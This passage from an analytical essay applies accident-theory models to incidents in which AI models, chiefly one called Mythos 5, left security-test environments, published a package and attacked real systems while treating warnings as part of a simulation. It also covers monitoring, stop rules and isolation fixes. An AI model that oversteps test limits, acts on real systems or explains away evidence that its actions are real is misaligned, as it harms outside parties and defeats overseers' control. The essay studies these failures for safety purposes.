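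Reluctance to simplify would also have helped the investigation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted Claude's written explanation that it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on that explanation. Making this correction publicly, within six weeks, was consistent with the principle.

Irregular can reasonably defend itself against the charge of inattention. The models are supposed to attack, so its logs are full of attacks, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even vigilant staff would need tools that can distinguish permitted targets from real ones.

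### Signs of drift

The best evidence of drift comes from the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of some training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It trained Mythos 5 both with and without these tasks. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and the score was roughly level with the previous model's. Anthropic released this version because employees found it much more usable.

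This closely resembles what Dekker describes. The loss was small, the comparison was with a recent model rather than a fixed standard, and the benefit to users was obvious. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), while the released model averaged 4.1.

Anthropic says there was also strain elsewhere in the company. By spring 2026, it says, it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It froze changes to those tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which could plausibly have created production pressure, but nobody has shown that haste caused the open connection.

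Some of the evidence does not point towards drift. Biased reasoning had generally declined across Anthropic's released models, with Mythos 5 as an exception. In April the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It overlooked outside evaluations in that effort, which is better described as a blind spot than a gradual decline.

Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident when discussing how past success can give false assurance. The escape shows that the agents were dangerous, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had grown complacent. The decision to let the June run continue supports their argument better, because staff had seen a warning and judged it tolerable.

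### The models side by side

| Accident model | What it finds | What it misses | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese | Heavy reliance on one layer, and a shared assumption behind the others | Why Claude continued its attacks | Layers that still work if the test is not sealed |
| Bow tie | Few barriers after Claude reached the internet | Causes that weaken both sides at once | Live monitoring and a working way to stop |
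| STPA | No confirmed check of the connection, and errors about reality or permission | Why accurate feedback did not correct Claude | Check every run, and state limits as instructions |
| Normal accident theory | Unplanned links between a fictional document, PyPI and automatic scanners | Simple mistakes that people could have prevented | Cut tests off from shared and public systems |
| High-reliability theory | Unexamined warnings and unwatched runs | Misbehaviour that looks like normal test activity | Investigate odd runs and let staff stop them |
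| Drift | A small concession in training, and overloaded reviewers | A connection that may have been open from the start | Compare each new model with a fixed standard |

The accident models lead to more similar recommendations than their theories would suggest. Nearly any of them would give an analyst reason to check the connection and watch the runs. They differ most on what to do next. An analyst who used only the Swiss cheese model might never have asked how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and one who looked only for drift might have left the connection open.

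### A component that discounts evidence

None of these models easily accounts for a component that receives good evidence about its surroundings and explains it away. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, without the earlier context. The copies labelled 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only three results, about 1%.

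Evidence that the target was real also had surprisingly little effect on what Mythos 5 did. In reruns starting just before it committed to its plan, adding such evidence increased how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet made it abandon the original plan in every rerun, and it still looked for a simulated route in 22% of them.

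The model's answers also changed after it decided to publish the package. Researchers interrupted the transcript at different points to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, almost none did. Anthropic found no clear evidence that it was knowingly dishonest. Many of the model's training tasks were simulations, so it may have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure.

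In STPA, Mythos 5's reinterpretation of warnings can count as a wrong process model, but the usual remedy is better feedback, and Mythos 5 already had good feedback. It can also count as a hole in the Swiss cheese model, but an ordinary hole in one layer of defence does not cause the next layer to fail. Vaughan's account of Challenger is the closest fit, because NASA's managers also reinterpreted warnings after committing themselves to a course. However, they did so over years and in meetings that other people could join, while Mythos 5 did it alone within a single session.

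The comparison with NASA suggests that someone uncommitted to the task should judge the evidence. For an AI agent, that could be a fresh copy of the model that sees only the latest results and can pause the run. The 79% figure is encouraging, but a company would first have to measure how often fresh copies mistake a good simulation for the real internet. Otherwise the copies might stop nearly every realistic test.

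### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Partners should block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that each task is solvable. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it can't. Live monitors must flag violations to a person and end the exercise. In Anthropic's own tests, a new classifier blocks attempted escapes.

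Newer Claude models also did better in a simulation of the incidents, but not well enough to make those controls unnecessary. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not predict their behavior on the real internet.

OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule removes some of the reliance on staff judgment, which failed in June. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198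 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

Most of these changes add layers, improve feedback or make it easier to stop. They do less about the pressures that drift theory emphasises. Irregular promised more manual review, a team to challenge its assumptions and repeated checks for real companies that share names with the fictional ones, but it did not list longer deadlines among its changes. Anthropic did say it would no longer accept the trade-off between alignment and usability that it made with Mythos 5. Outsiders could test that promise by asking to see the versions it rejects.

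### Shared learning

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July shows how quickly one company's report can help another. Anthropic began its review two days later and found its first three incidents the next day. Meta's disclosure followed within two weeks. Anthropic also built a simulation from OpenAI's published account to test its own models.

Before July, the companies had learned little from each other. The open connection had affected a Claude model in January and Gemini in May. Google's case became public only in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) accuses the company of staying silent for months. If Google knew in May, an early warning could have led Anthropic to check its tests two months sooner.

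The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. It is right about the common cause, since several rivals relied on one supplier. But it leaves out how the models responded differently to similar conditions, and the UK institute's case, where the connection was open on purpose.

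A shared supplier could also have spread the lesson fastest, because it could see tests from several developers. Irregular instead timed its public account to follow its customers' own disclosures. That respects their confidentiality but slows warnings to everyone else. Developers could solve this with contracts that let a testing company immediately tell all its customers about a dangerous fault, without naming the customer whose test revealed it.
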